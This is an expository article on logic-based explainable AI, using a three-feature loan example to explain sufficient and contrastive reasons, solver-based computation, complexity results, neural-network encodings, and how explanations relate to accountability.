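# Logic-based formal semantics for explaining and attributing the decisions of AI systems

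## Decisions as functions and decisions as processes

Banks, employers and public agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A rejected applicant may ask what the decision was based on, and a court or regulator may ask who is responsible for it. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) criticizes most of the field's methods for not guaranteeing that their explanations are correct. Marques-Silva works on the stricter, logic-based alternative, a field he dates to 2018 and 2019. It starts from a formal semantics, which is a mathematical statement of what a system's inputs, states and outputs are, and of when a sentence about them is true. An explanation is then either true or false, and someone can prove which.

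### The loan example

*Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems* (Lorini, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A bank looks at three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: a permanent job, a monthly salary over €3,000, and EU citizenship. It lends to anyone who has a permanent job, or who has both the high salary and EU citizenship, and refuses everybody else.

| Permanent job | Salary over €3,000 | EU citizen | Decision | |
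|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | applicant A |
| no | no | yes | refuse | |
| no | yes | no | refuse | applicant B |
| yes | no | no | grant | |
| no | yes | yes | grant | |
| yes | no | yes | grant | |
| yes | yes | no | grant | |
| yes | yes | yes | grant | |

Each of the three facts is a feature, an input variable of the system. Each row is an instance, a complete assignment of values to the features. The bank refuses both applicant A, who has none of the three advantages, and applicant B (Lorini calls him Bob), who has only the salary.

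The table gives exactly one decision for each instance, so it describes a function, and a system that computes such a function is a classifier. The table has eight rows for three yes-or-no features, but it would have more than 10^30 rows for a hundred, so reasoning about a realistic system requires a more compact description.

### Formulas, entailment and solvers

Propositional logic supplies one. Its formulas consist of variables that are either true or false, joined by "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). If p stands for the permanent job, s for the high salary and c for citizenship, the bank's rule for granting a loan is p ∨ (s ∧ c). An instance satisfies a formula if the formula is true under the instance's values, which we check by evaluating the innermost parts first. For B, s is true and c is false, so s ∧ c is false. Since p is also false, the whole formula is false and B gets no loan.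 Liu and Lorini (2021) note in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* that any function from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output can be written as such a formula.

A formula F entails a formula G if every instance that satisfies F also satisfies G. In the loan example, ¬p ∧ ¬s entails refusal because both rows of the table with neither a permanent job nor a high salary end in "refuse". The formula ¬p alone does not entail refusal, because a citizen with a high salary gets the loan without a permanent job.

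Entailment covers every possible instance, so it depends on which instances count as possible. Liu and Lorini let a model leave out combinations that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man. If the bank accepted applications only from EU citizens, four rows of the table would disappear, and a high salary would by itself entail approval. Two people may therefore disagree about an explanation because they disagree about which applicants are possible.

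Programs called solvers can check large formulas. A SAT (satisfiability) solver determines whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true, and returns one if it exists. It can also test entailment, since F entails G exactly when no assignment satisfies F ∧ ¬G. To find out whether the lack of a permanent job guarantees refusal, one gives the solver ¬p ∧ (p ∨ (s ∧ c)). It returns p false, s true, c true, so the citizen with the high salary is a counterexample. Adding ¬s makes the formula unsatisfiable, which means that lacking both a permanent job and a high salary guarantees refusal. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles formulas that contain, for example, numbers and inequalities, so the salary can be entered as an amount in euros.

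SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for all formulas would yield fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems. Formulas from practical problems tend to be much easier than the worst case, and modern solvers can handle millions of variables and constraints, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026). For explanations, being able to check an answer without trusting the solver matters even more than speed. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by plugging it into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer can come with a proof, which a small, formally verified program then checks; the SAT Competition's *Output Format* for 2026 requires such proofs from every entrant in the main track. Green and colleagues relied on this kind of checking when they had a coding agent write hundreds of specialised solvers from scratch, at an average cost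 of $37 each. A solver they assembled from over a hundred prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. A mistake in the machine-written code could waste time, but the checker would reject any wrong answer it produced.

The checker verifies only answers about the formula. Someone still has to show that the formula describes the system the bank runs.

### Two programs for one function

A program that makes the bank's decisions has to examine the three facts in some order, and the table doesn't specify which. Here are two programs that give the same decisions as the table on all eight rows.

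The job-first program tests whether the applicant has a permanent job and grants the loan if so. Otherwise it tests the salary and refuses the loan if the salary is low. It tests citizenship only for applicants with a high salary but no permanent job.

The citizenship-first program tests citizenship and then the job. It grants the loan to anyone with a permanent job. Among applicants without one, it refuses non-citizens and tests only citizens' salaries.

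| | Run on applicant A | Run on applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Job-first | no job, low salary, refuse | no job, high salary, not a citizen, refuse |
| Citizenship-first | not a citizen, no job, refuse | not a citizen, no job, refuse |

The job-first program stops on A without ever looking at citizenship. The citizenship-first program stops on A without ever looking at salary.

A function-level account of a decision depends only on which input gives which output, so it has to treat these two programs alike, while a process-level account also depends on the steps in between and can tell them apart. Much of the logical work on classifiers is function-level by design. Liu and Lorini point out that their models contain inputs and an output with no variables between them, so they avoid many disputes in the philosophy of causation, such as whether an explanation must describe a chain of events. This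 keeps the theory simple, but it also means the theory can't answer some reasonable questions.

Suppose A suspects that the bank held A's nationality against them. In the table, two different sets of facts about A each guarantee refusal: no job with low salary, and no job with no citizenship. (Minimal sets of this kind are sufficient reasons, the subject of the next section.) The function gives no basis for choosing between them. But the job-first program checked A's salary and the citizenship-first program checked A's citizenship, so A would surely like to know which program the bank uses. The table is still enough to show that the bank treats nationalities differently even if it uses the job-first program, because both programs refuse B and lend to a citizen who is otherwise like B.

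The steps can also mislead. The job-first program tests B's salary and finds it high before refusing B. An explanation read off the log would list the high salary among the grounds for refusal, but the bank refuses any non-citizen without a permanent job, whatever they earn. Both loan programs are decision trees, models in which each test leads to another test or to a decision. Such trees have a reputation for being self-explanatory. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found superfluous tests like this one almost everywhere they looked, including in trees from textbooks. They also proved that the number of features tested on a path can exceed the number needed for the decision by an arbitrarily large margin.

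How much of the process one needs to know depends on the question. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes knowing the algorithm a system follows, knowing how its code implements that algorithm, and knowing how the code ran on one occasion, with particular data and hardware. Programmers can implement one algorithm in many ways, so someone may know the algorithm without knowing how the program works.

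Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, similarly distinguish questions that a system's structure settles from questions that need a trace, the record of what happened in one run. They studied an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, which interviews candidates by chat and scores their answers. The tool's structure shows that a candidate's CV does not feed into the score. But finding out whether a language model or a person scored a particular candidate requires a trace. Automated components score most candidates and human evaluators score a minority, and the output that reaches the employer does not show which did.

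### What it takes to check an explanation

The loan function and the two programs show why explanations need precise definitions. The bank might write to A: "We refused your application because you are not an EU citizen." If "because" means that the lack of citizenship guarantees refusal, the letter is false, since a non-citizen with a permanent job gets a loan. If it means that A would have got the loan as a citizen, with nothing else changed, the letter is also false, since the table shows that a citizen with no job and a low salary is refused. If it means only that the bank's program tested A's citizenship before refusing, the letter is true of the citizenship-first program and false of the job-first one.

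If B receives the same letter, the guarantee still fails, but the claim about what would have happened is now true, because B would get the loan with citizenship. Both programs do test B's citizenship. A bank that never says which meaning it intends can switch to another whenever somebody objects. Once it commits to a definition, a single row of the table or a single log can refute its claim.

The danger extends beyond the toy bank example. Marques-Silva reports a growing number of results since 2019 in which model-agnostic tools, popular methods that ignore how a model works inside, gave unsound explanations. An explanation that takes the form of a guarantee is unsound if some instance fits it but gets a different decision, and a solver can find that instance. Brännström and colleagues worry about a less noticeable failure, in which an explanation satisfies the person who receives it but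 has no basis in the process that produced the decision.

Checking does require access to the function, which the applicant seldom has. In Lorini's example, B knows that he was refused, that a permanent job always brings success, and that applicants with neither the job nor the salary always fail. Two functions fit what he knows, the bank's real one and a simpler one that lends only to people with permanent jobs. Under the real function, the smallest set of facts that guarantees his refusal is that he lacks both a permanent job and EU citizenship. Under the simpler function, the lack of a permanent job is enough. So B's refusal has a correct explanation, but he cannot yet know what it is. If he learns that the bank's rule sometimes favours EU citizens, he can eliminate the simpler function and work out the explanation himself.

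Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, show that when the set of instances is finite and the function is fully known, every decision has at least one explanation of this type. An observer with partial knowledge may have no such explanation that they can know to be correct.

### Explaining, attributing and answering for a decision

Explaining a decision means saying why it came out as it did. Attribution is narrower, and means assigning a decision, or shares of it, to an input, a step inside the system, or a person or organisation. "Every applicant with neither the job nor the citizenship is refused a loan" explains B's refusal without dividing it into shares. "Two thirds of the refusal was due to the missing job" would be an attribution, but it could not be judged true or false without a definition of the shares.

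When a decision could be attributed to a person or a machine, the answer can lie outside the AI system. Brännström and colleagues compared several ways of fitting the recruitment tool into the municipality's hiring. In the arrangement that relies on the tool least, it removes applicants who miss the formal requirements, and human recruiters assess everyone else. In the one that relies on it most, only candidates above a cut-off in the tool's ranking go on to the later stages, and the process excludes the rest directly. The tool could be the same software in both cases, but a middling candidate might be rejected by a recruiter in the first and excluded because of the ranking in the second. An analyst can see this difference in a diagram of the whole process, but not by examining the tool alone.

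*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed the definition for European public bodies, but it carries over well to other settings. In his view, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He also argues that transparency is not enough, because it does not oblige any particular forum to examine the actor's conduct.

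If a bank published its formula, its program's code and the log of every run, A and B could verify each explanation given above. But nobody would yet have had to justify lending on easier terms to EU citizens, and the table contains no justification for that choice. The opposite problem arises if a court penalises the bank for a refusal that no one has managed to reconstruct. A legal duty to explain, where one exists, helps supply information, but it has to fall on somebody. Bovens's actor is an individual or an organisation. The loan program is neither, so the bank or someone who works there has to appear before the forum.

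## Reasons that are sufficient for a decision

A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of an instance's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The set is minimal if dropping any member would lose the guarantee. For example, B's lack of a permanent job and lack of EU citizenship together guarantee that the loan is refused, but neither does alone, so the two form a sufficient reason for the refusal.

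Write κ for the function that the classifier computes, v for the instance and c for the decision κ(v). A set X of features guarantees the decision if

for every instance x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

X is a sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision and no proper subset of X does.

The notion has three names in the literature. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call it a "sufficient reason" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* and credit the idea to a 2018 paper by Shih, Choi and Darwiche, which used the term "PI-explanation". PI stands for prime implicant, a combination of feature values that entails a formula but no longer does if any value is removed. Refusal by the bank has two prime implicants, "no job and low salary" and "no job and no citizenship". Both are true of A, so A's refusal has two sufficient reasons. B has a high salary, so the only sufficient reason for B's refusal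 is "no job and no citizenship".

The third name, abductive explanation, comes from *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018). Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to premises that would account for it. Shih and colleagues had translated one kind of probabilistic classifier into a decision diagram and derived explanations from it. Ignatiev and colleagues objected that such a diagram can be exponentially large, and proposed describing the model as constraints and querying a solver instead.

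If X is a sufficient reason for the decision c, anyone who shares the values in X also gets c. Without this guarantee, an explanation tool can give the same reason for opposite decisions. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) illustrates this with an invented bank, which tells Clive that it declined his loan because of his age range and income range. His friend Bessie then finds that the bank approved her loan and gave the same two reasons. With real model-agnostic tools, such clashes occurred in up to 99.7% of cases for some datasets and models.

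### Finding a sufficient reason with a solver

An instance's feature values together guarantee its decision, so one can start with all of them and discard those that aren't needed for the guarantee. The deletion algorithm goes through the features one at a time, freeing each and using the solver to look for a counterexample, which is an instance that agrees with all the values still fixed but gets a different decision. If a counterexample exists, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free.

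Here is a run on applicant A, who has no job, a low salary and no citizenship.

| Feature to free | Values still fixed | Counterexample (someone who gets a loan) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| citizenship | no job, low salary | none | drop citizenship |
| salary | no job | no job, high salary, citizen | keep salary |
| job | low salary | permanent job, low salary | keep job |

The result is {job, salary} if the algorithm frees citizenship before salary. If it frees salary first, the solver finds no counterexample among people with neither a job nor citizenship, so the algorithm drops salary. Freeing citizenship as well would allow a counterexample, the jobless citizen with a high salary, so the algorithm keeps citizenship and the result is {job, citizenship}.

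One pass is enough because freeing more features cannot remove the counterexample that made a guarantee fail. The number of solver calls therefore equals the number of features.

For A, {job, salary} matches the trace of the job-first program, and {job, citizenship} matches the trace of the citizenship-first program. These matches are not evidence of which program the bank runs, because the algorithm used only the formula, and whoever ran it chose the order in which to free the features. For B, the algorithm returns {job, citizenship} whatever the order, although the job-first program also tests B's salary. A bank that would rather not mention citizenship can free it first and send A {job, salary}, an explanation that is both true and minimal.

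### Relevant features

A can counter this by asking instead whether citizenship occurs in any sufficient reason for the refusal. If it does, it is a relevant feature. Citizenship is relevant to the refusal even though the bank would still refuse A if A were a citizen.

If a feature is relevant to one decision, then there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different decisions. For example, A's reason {no job, no citizenship} is minimal, so having no job isn't enough to guarantee refusal, and a jobless citizen with a high salary does get a loan. If that person were not a citizen, A's whole reason would apply and the bank must refuse, so two applicants who differ only in citizenship get different decisions. The same argument works for any function and any relevant feature, and it explains a remark by Darwiche and Hirth that one can sometimes prove a classifier biased from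 the reasons behind an unbiased decision. The converse fails, because salary is irrelevant to B's refusal but matters to other applicants.

Darwiche and Hirth call a feature value necessary if it occurs in every sufficient reason for the decision. Changing only one necessary value always changes the decision. The lack of a job is necessary for A's refusal, so A would get the loan with a job. For B, the lack of a job and the lack of citizenship are both necessary, so B would get the loan with either a job or citizenship. In some functions, changing several necessary values at once can leave the decision the same, but for entirely different reasons.

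In this semantics, a decision happens because of a set of values only if that set is its only sufficient reason. The bank may say that it refused B because B has neither a permanent job nor EU citizenship. It cannot make such a statement about A, whose refusal has two sufficient reasons. It can say that it would refuse A even if A were an EU citizen, because A has no job and a low salary, which would then be the only sufficient reason.

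### How hard the computation is

The whole procedure is fast for a decision tree. Fixed values guarantee a refusal if no path that ends in a loan is compatible with them, so it is enough to check each of those paths. A tree has no more such paths than nodes, so the time grows polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list other families with polynomial algorithms, including naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers (where raising an input never lowers the output) and several restricted forms of logical formula.

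Sufficient reasons are harder to find for random forests, in which many trees vote. Even checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a forest's decision requires both proving that no counterexample exists while those features are fixed and finding a counterexample for each feature when it is dropped. This checking problem is complete for Dᴾ, the class of problems that combine these two kinds of task.

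Such worst-case results predict practical performance rather poorly. The choice of solver mattered more than the complexity class when Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, compared two explainers on 20 datasets. The forests had 100 trees up to six levels deep, and the time limit was 100 seconds per instance. PyXAI, which relies on SAT solving, found a sufficient reason every time. Their own system, which uses a form of logic programming, finished in 57.7% of cases.

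Finding a smallest sufficient reason takes more computation than finding a minimal one. Suppose an applicant with all three advantages gets a loan. {job} and {salary, citizenship} are both minimal sufficient reasons, and the deletion algorithm returns the longer one if it frees the job first. Ignatiev and colleagues guarantee the shorter one by using the solver's counterexamples to guide the search. The program starts with the empty set as its candidate. If the solver finds a counterexample, the answer must include at least one of the features on which the counterexample differs from the applicant. The program records that requirement, tries a smallest set that meets all the requirements so far, and repeats until the solver finds no counterexample.

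Finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many solver calls. The problem is NP-hard even for decision trees. For models in general, it is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and experts believe it would stay hard even with an instant SAT solver. The benefit is also small, since experiments have not shown the smallest explanations to be much shorter than the ones the deletion algorithm finds.

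The question A most wants answered, whether citizenship is relevant, can be decided in polynomial time for decision trees, but for a function written as an "or" of "and"s it also belongs to that higher level of complexity. Showing that citizenship is irrelevant requires showing that no sufficient reason includes it; finding one sufficient reason without it is not enough.

### Neural networks as constraints

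A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. In the networks this research usually studies, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The sum is easy to write as a linear equation, but the encoding must also represent the ReLU's kink at zero.

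Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show how with a network of a single neuron. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and answers 1 if max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is above zero. The constraints are:

- x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s, where t and s are at least 0
- if z = 1 then t ≤ 0, and if z = 0 then s ≤ 0, where z is 0 or 1
- the answer is 1 exactly when t > 0

Here t is the neuron's output, s is the amount by which the sum falls below zero, and z indicates whether the neuron is off. For the instance x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the network answers 1. If the algorithm frees x₁, the solver can set it to 0. The sum becomes −0.5, which forces t = 0, s = 0.5 and the answer 0, so x₁ has to stay fixed. If the algorithm frees x₂ instead, the solver can only raise the sum to 1.5 and the answer remains 1, so the sufficient reason is {x₁}.

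Larger networks repeat these constraints for every neuron. Their last layer has one output for each class, and the network picks the class with the largest output, so a counterexample is an input for which another class's output is at least as large as that of the originally predicted class. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers handle such problems, which have linear constraints over both real and whole numbers. Solving them can take a long time because each neuron adds a variable like z. A network with 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, and in the worst case the solver has to work through an exponential number of them.

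The time needed to compute explanations can grow steeply as a network gains layers. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers of 16 neurons each on small tables of data. For a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the standard method took a total of 10 seconds to explain their sample of instances with two layers, 70 seconds with three and 3,318 seconds with four.

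Two recent improvements target the on-off variables. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first try to avoid calling the solver. When the algorithm frees a feature, their program computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take. In their example, input x₁ lies between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the two outputs are the sum and the difference of these. For the instance x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.2, the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class. With x₂ free, the first output lies between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges don't overlap, so the algorithm can drop x₂ without calling the solver.

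With x₁ free and x₂ fixed, the ranges are 0.2 to 1.4 and −0.3 to 0.9. This overlap is inconclusive because the method treats the neurons as if they varied independently and so may overstate the ranges. The solver is therefore needed, and it would find that x₁ = 0 produces a tie, so x₁ must stay. The ranges still help simplify the solver's task. If a neuron's sum is always positive or never positive, its on-off variable is unnecessary and the program removes it.

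Queiroz and colleagues get narrower ranges by slicing, which means cutting an input's range in half and checking each half separately. A guarantee holds for the whole range exactly when it holds for both halves. Within one half, more of the neurons may be permanently on or off, but each sliced input doubles the number of problems, so slicing three inputs turns one problem into eight.

Neither method changes the explanations' guarantees. The table gives total times in seconds for some of the networks.

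| Data | Network | Instances' features | Standard method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6 layers of 12 neurons | 64 | 3,505 | 376 (ranges) |
| MNIST | 6 layers of 8 | 784 | 9,171 | 2,513 (ranges) |
| MNIST | 4 layers of 8 | 784 | 1,456 | 2,444 (ranges) |
| Heart-Statlog | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 13 | 3,318 | 1,974 (three slices) |
| Australian | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 14 | 6,156 | 3,867 (three slices) |
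| Auto | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 25 | 387 | 460 (three slices) |

Both methods slow down many of the easier cases, and slicing never helped on networks with two hidden layers. The 2,513 seconds for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, covered 20 images, or about two minutes each. The solver took only 0.13 seconds. Nearly all the rest was spent on work outside the solver, and better programming might well reduce that time further. The definition applies to a network of any size, but none of these networks has more than about a hundred hidden neurons, so the experiments give no evidence that anyone could compute a sufficient reason for a large one.

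### Too long, and too many

A minimal reason can still be too long to read. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, computed sufficient reasons for boosted trees, models that add up scores from many small trees. On the Spambase dataset, which has 57 features, the reasons contained about 13 features on average. Dropping any feature from one of these reasons would lose that reason's guarantee. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge the problem of length and cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind.

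Another remedy is to let each condition in a reason cover a wider range of values. Darwiche's *Logic for Explainable AI* discusses a decision tree that classifies patients by age and body mass index (BMI) and answers "yes" for a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28. If reasons can use only the intervals that the tree distinguishes, the sufficient reason is that the patient is at least 40 and has a BMI from 27 up to 30. Wider ranges allow two better reasons: an age of at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or an age of at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. These are no shorter, but the patient learns much more from them about which other ages and BMIs would lead to the same decision.

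Another problem is that the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Takemura and colleagues tried to list every majority explanation, a variant for random forests in which the fixed values must guarantee the vote of each tree in some majority of the forest. Their system completed the list within 100 seconds for only 6.4% of instances. The completed lists averaged about 22,000 explanations per decision on one dataset and 133,000 on another. Whoever chooses which explanation to show an applicant therefore has a great deal of discretion.

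Darwiche and Hirth combine all the sufficient reasons into a single formula, the complete reason. For A, the complete reason is having no job and either a low salary or no citizenship. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out that this formula can remain compact even when the list of sufficient reasons is exponentially long. For models in a suitable logical form, a program can extract the formula in linear time and then check it for bias without listing the individual reasons. However, converting a model to that form may produce something exponentially large, which was Ignatiev and colleagues' complaint about decision diagrams. The applicant may not need the formula, since a question such as whether their citizenship is relevant has a yes-or-no answer however many reasons there are.

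### Applicants who do not exist

Sufficient reasons have to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. "No permanent job" fails as a sufficient reason for A's refusal only because of the citizen who has no permanent job but earns over €3,000. If the bank replies that nobody without a permanent job earns that much, it can add this to the formula as a constraint. The solver then finds no counterexample, and the lack of a permanent job becomes A's only sufficient reason.

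Constraints of this kind remove possible counterexamples, so a set that guaranteed the decision before still does, and reasons tend to get shorter. In 2022, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cited work by Gorji and Rubin on this idea, which they regarded as preliminary. But the constraint in this example also makes citizenship irrelevant, which hides the bank's different treatment of citizens and non-citizens. The constraint is also false, because B has a high salary and no permanent job. Anyone who relies on a constrained explanation needs to see the constraints and be able to challenge them.

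A more cautious restriction is to consider only applicants similar to the one in question. Suppose the bank enters salaries in euros and A earns €1,500. If salary may vary by at most €1,000 in either direction, it never passes the threshold, and within that neighbourhood the lack of a job again guarantees refusal by itself. Narrow ranges also help the solver, for the same reason as slicing. The explanation is correct within the neighbourhood, but it would mislead A if A were a few months from citizenship and about to start a temporary job at €3,500.

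### Guarantees short of certainty

A set of fixed values is not sufficient if there is even one exception among millions of instances, which may be too strict. Marques-Silva notes that a set is sufficient exactly when the decision has probability 1 given the fixed values. A probabilistic version replaces 1 with a lower threshold. If all eight rows of the bank's table are equally likely, the bank refuses three of the four applicants without a permanent job, so "no job" explains A's refusal at a threshold of 75%. The probability depends on the population as well as on the function, so it could be 99% if real applicants without a permanent job are hardly ever high-earning citizens.

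When the guarantee is relaxed to a probability threshold, fixing more features can weaken it. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the bank refuses the applicant who is a citizen with no job and a low salary. Fixing the lack of a job makes the probability of refusal exactly 75%. Fixing citizenship as well lowers it to 50%, since one of the two remaining applicants gets a loan. The deletion algorithm depends on this never happening, as it never does with ordinary guarantees. If the algorithm frees salary first, the probability drops to 50%, so it keeps salary. It then drops citizenship, keeps the job and returns {job, salary}, although {job} alone would have met the threshold.

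Exact computation is harder too, because the program must count instances instead of finding one. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider it impractical for most models. They report a polynomial-time method for decision trees that uses a looser definition, but it gives only weak guarantees about the quality of the result. The applicant can also do less with a claim of 75% than with a claim of certainty, which one counterexample would refute. Individual exceptions don't refute the 75% claim, so B can do nothing with it without data on the other applicants.

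Chagas and colleagues have the opposite worry, that the ordinary guarantee is too weak because it guarantees the decision but not the model's confidence in it. In one of their examples, a boosted-tree model was 98% confident in its prediction, but the five-feature sufficient reason also covered instances for which the model was only 51% confident. A different set of six features guaranteed at least 89% confidence.

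To find such sets, they had the solver compute the lowest confidence that the free features allow, instead of checking whether any counterexample exists. The deletion algorithm then keeps a feature fixed if freeing it would take that minimum below a chosen threshold. Unlike probability, the lowest confidence can never rise as more features become free, so a single pass still yields a minimal set. For positive predictions on Spambase, the strictest threshold they tried raised the average guarantee from 52% to 89% and the average length from 13 features to 19. A stronger guarantee did not always require a longer explanation. Depending on the dataset and the predicted class, between 1% and 34% of instances had another explanation with just as many features and a stronger guarantee, which the ordinary algorithm had missed.

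## Changes that would have altered a decision

From a sufficient reason, an applicant learns what guaranteed the refusal, but may care more about what would have prevented it. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose change, with the rest held fixed, can alter the decision. In the notation of the last section, a set Y of features can alter the decision if

for some instance x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

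Y is a contrastive reason if it can alter the decision and no proper subset of Y can.

Applicant A, who has no job, a low salary and no citizenship, has two contrastive reasons, {job} and {salary, citizenship}. A permanent job alone would get A the loan, and so would a high salary and citizenship together. Citizenship alone wouldn't be enough. Nor would a high salary alone, because it would put A in the same position as applicant B, whom the bank refuses. B already has the high salary, so B's contrastive reasons are {job} and {citizenship}.

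When a feature has more than two values, some changes to the features in a contrastive reason may alter the decision while others do not. If the bank records salaries in euros and A earns €1,500, {salary, citizenship} is still a contrastive reason, but a raise to €2,000 would not be enough. A contrastive reason therefore needs a witness, an instance with specific new values that gets the other decision.

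A solver finds both a contrastive reason and its witness by running the deletion algorithm in reverse. The program starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, freeing a feature again only if fixing it would leave no instance with a different decision. The features still free at the end form the contrastive reason, and the last instance the solver found is the witness.

### How the two kinds of reason fit together

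The sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. The same is true with the two kinds of reason swapped. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this theorem, called minimal hitting-set duality, from an older one about inconsistent formulas, which goes back to Reiter's work on diagnosis.

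For A, a set that shares an element with both {job} and {salary, citizenship} must contain job and at least one of salary and citizenship. The minimal such sets are {job, salary} and {job, citizenship}, which are A's two sufficient reasons. Conversely, a set shares an element with both sufficient reasons if it contains job, or if it contains both salary and citizenship. The minimal such sets are the original two, {job} and {salary, citizenship}.

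If the values of the features in a set X guarantee the decision, and changing the features in a set Y can alter it, then X and Y share at least one feature. Otherwise, one could alter the decision by changing only the features in Y while every value in X stayed the same, which contradicts the guarantee.

Now suppose X meets every contrastive reason but does not guarantee the decision. Then some counterexample agrees with the applicant on all of X. The features on which it differs lie outside X and can alter the decision, so they include a contrastive reason that X does not meet, which contradicts the assumption. The sets that guarantee the decision are therefore the same as the sets that meet every contrastive reason, so the minimal ones are the same too. The same argument with the roles exchanged proves the other half of the theorem. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified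 Inputs* (2023) uses a similar argument for instances with missing values.

It follows that a feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive reason, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a separate result. A can therefore prove that citizenship is relevant by pointing to the contrastive reason {salary, citizenship}. The necessary features from the last section are those that form a contrastive reason by themselves, as job does for A.

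### Listing every reason

The theorem also gives a way to list all reasons of both kinds. The program repeatedly picks a set of features to fix. The set must share a feature with every contrastive reason found so far and contain no sufficient reason found so far. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program shrinks the set of features that differ to a new contrastive reason. If there is none, it shrinks the fixed set to a new sufficient reason. Here is a run on A.

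| Features to fix | Counterexample (someone who gets a loan) | New reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | all three advantages | contrastive: {salary, citizenship} |
| salary | permanent job, low salary | contrastive: {job} |
| job, salary | none | sufficient: {job, salary} |
| job, citizenship | none | sufficient: {job, citizenship} |

The next set would have to contain job and either salary or citizenship, but any such set contains a sufficient reason already on the list, so the program stops. Both lists are complete, because if a reason of either kind were missing, there would be another set to try.

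Finding a smallest set that shares at least one element with each of the others is NP-hard. However, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern optimisation solvers can do it in practice, and that this approach is often faster than searching directly for a smallest sufficient reason.

Decision trees don't need this procedure for contrastive reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one can compute all of them in polynomial time. Each path that ends in the other decision gives a set of tests on which the applicant departs from that path. The contrastive reasons are the sets that remain after discarding any set that contains another. The job-first program has two paths to a loan. A departs from one on job and from the other on salary and citizenship, so A's two contrastive reasons are job alone and salary together with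 citizenship.

A decision can have far fewer contrastive reasons than sufficient ones. Suppose a lender has 20 separate pairs of conditions and lends to anyone who satisfies both conditions in at least one pair. If an applicant satisfies none of the 40 conditions, the denial has 20 contrastive reasons, one for each pair, but over a million sufficient reasons, because each consists of one unmet condition from every pair. If the lender instead required at least one condition from every pair, the denial would have 20 sufficient reasons and over a million contrastive ones.

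### Nearest counterfactuals, adversarial examples and advice

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that a counterfactual, "if this had been so, that would have been so", is true if "that" holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which "this" holds. Liu and Lorini apply this to classifiers by treating instances as worlds and measuring closeness by the number of features on which they differ. "If A had had a job or a high salary, A would have got the loan" is then false, because one of the closest instances is B, who did not get the loan. "If A had had a job and citizenship, A would have got the loan" is true, but {job, citizenship} is not a contrastive reason, since the job alone would have been enough. Liu and Lorini prove that every contrastive reason gives a true counterfactual, but the converse holds in general only for single features.

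Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining a decision with a nearby instance that gets a different decision. The nearest instance depends on the distance measure. For example, a citizen without a permanent job who earns €2,990 has the contrastive reasons {job} and {salary}. A nearest-instance method would probably return a raise of just over €10 and omit the job. Weighting euros and jobs differently could change the answer. Contrastive reasons need no such weighting, but they don't show that one change is much smaller than another.

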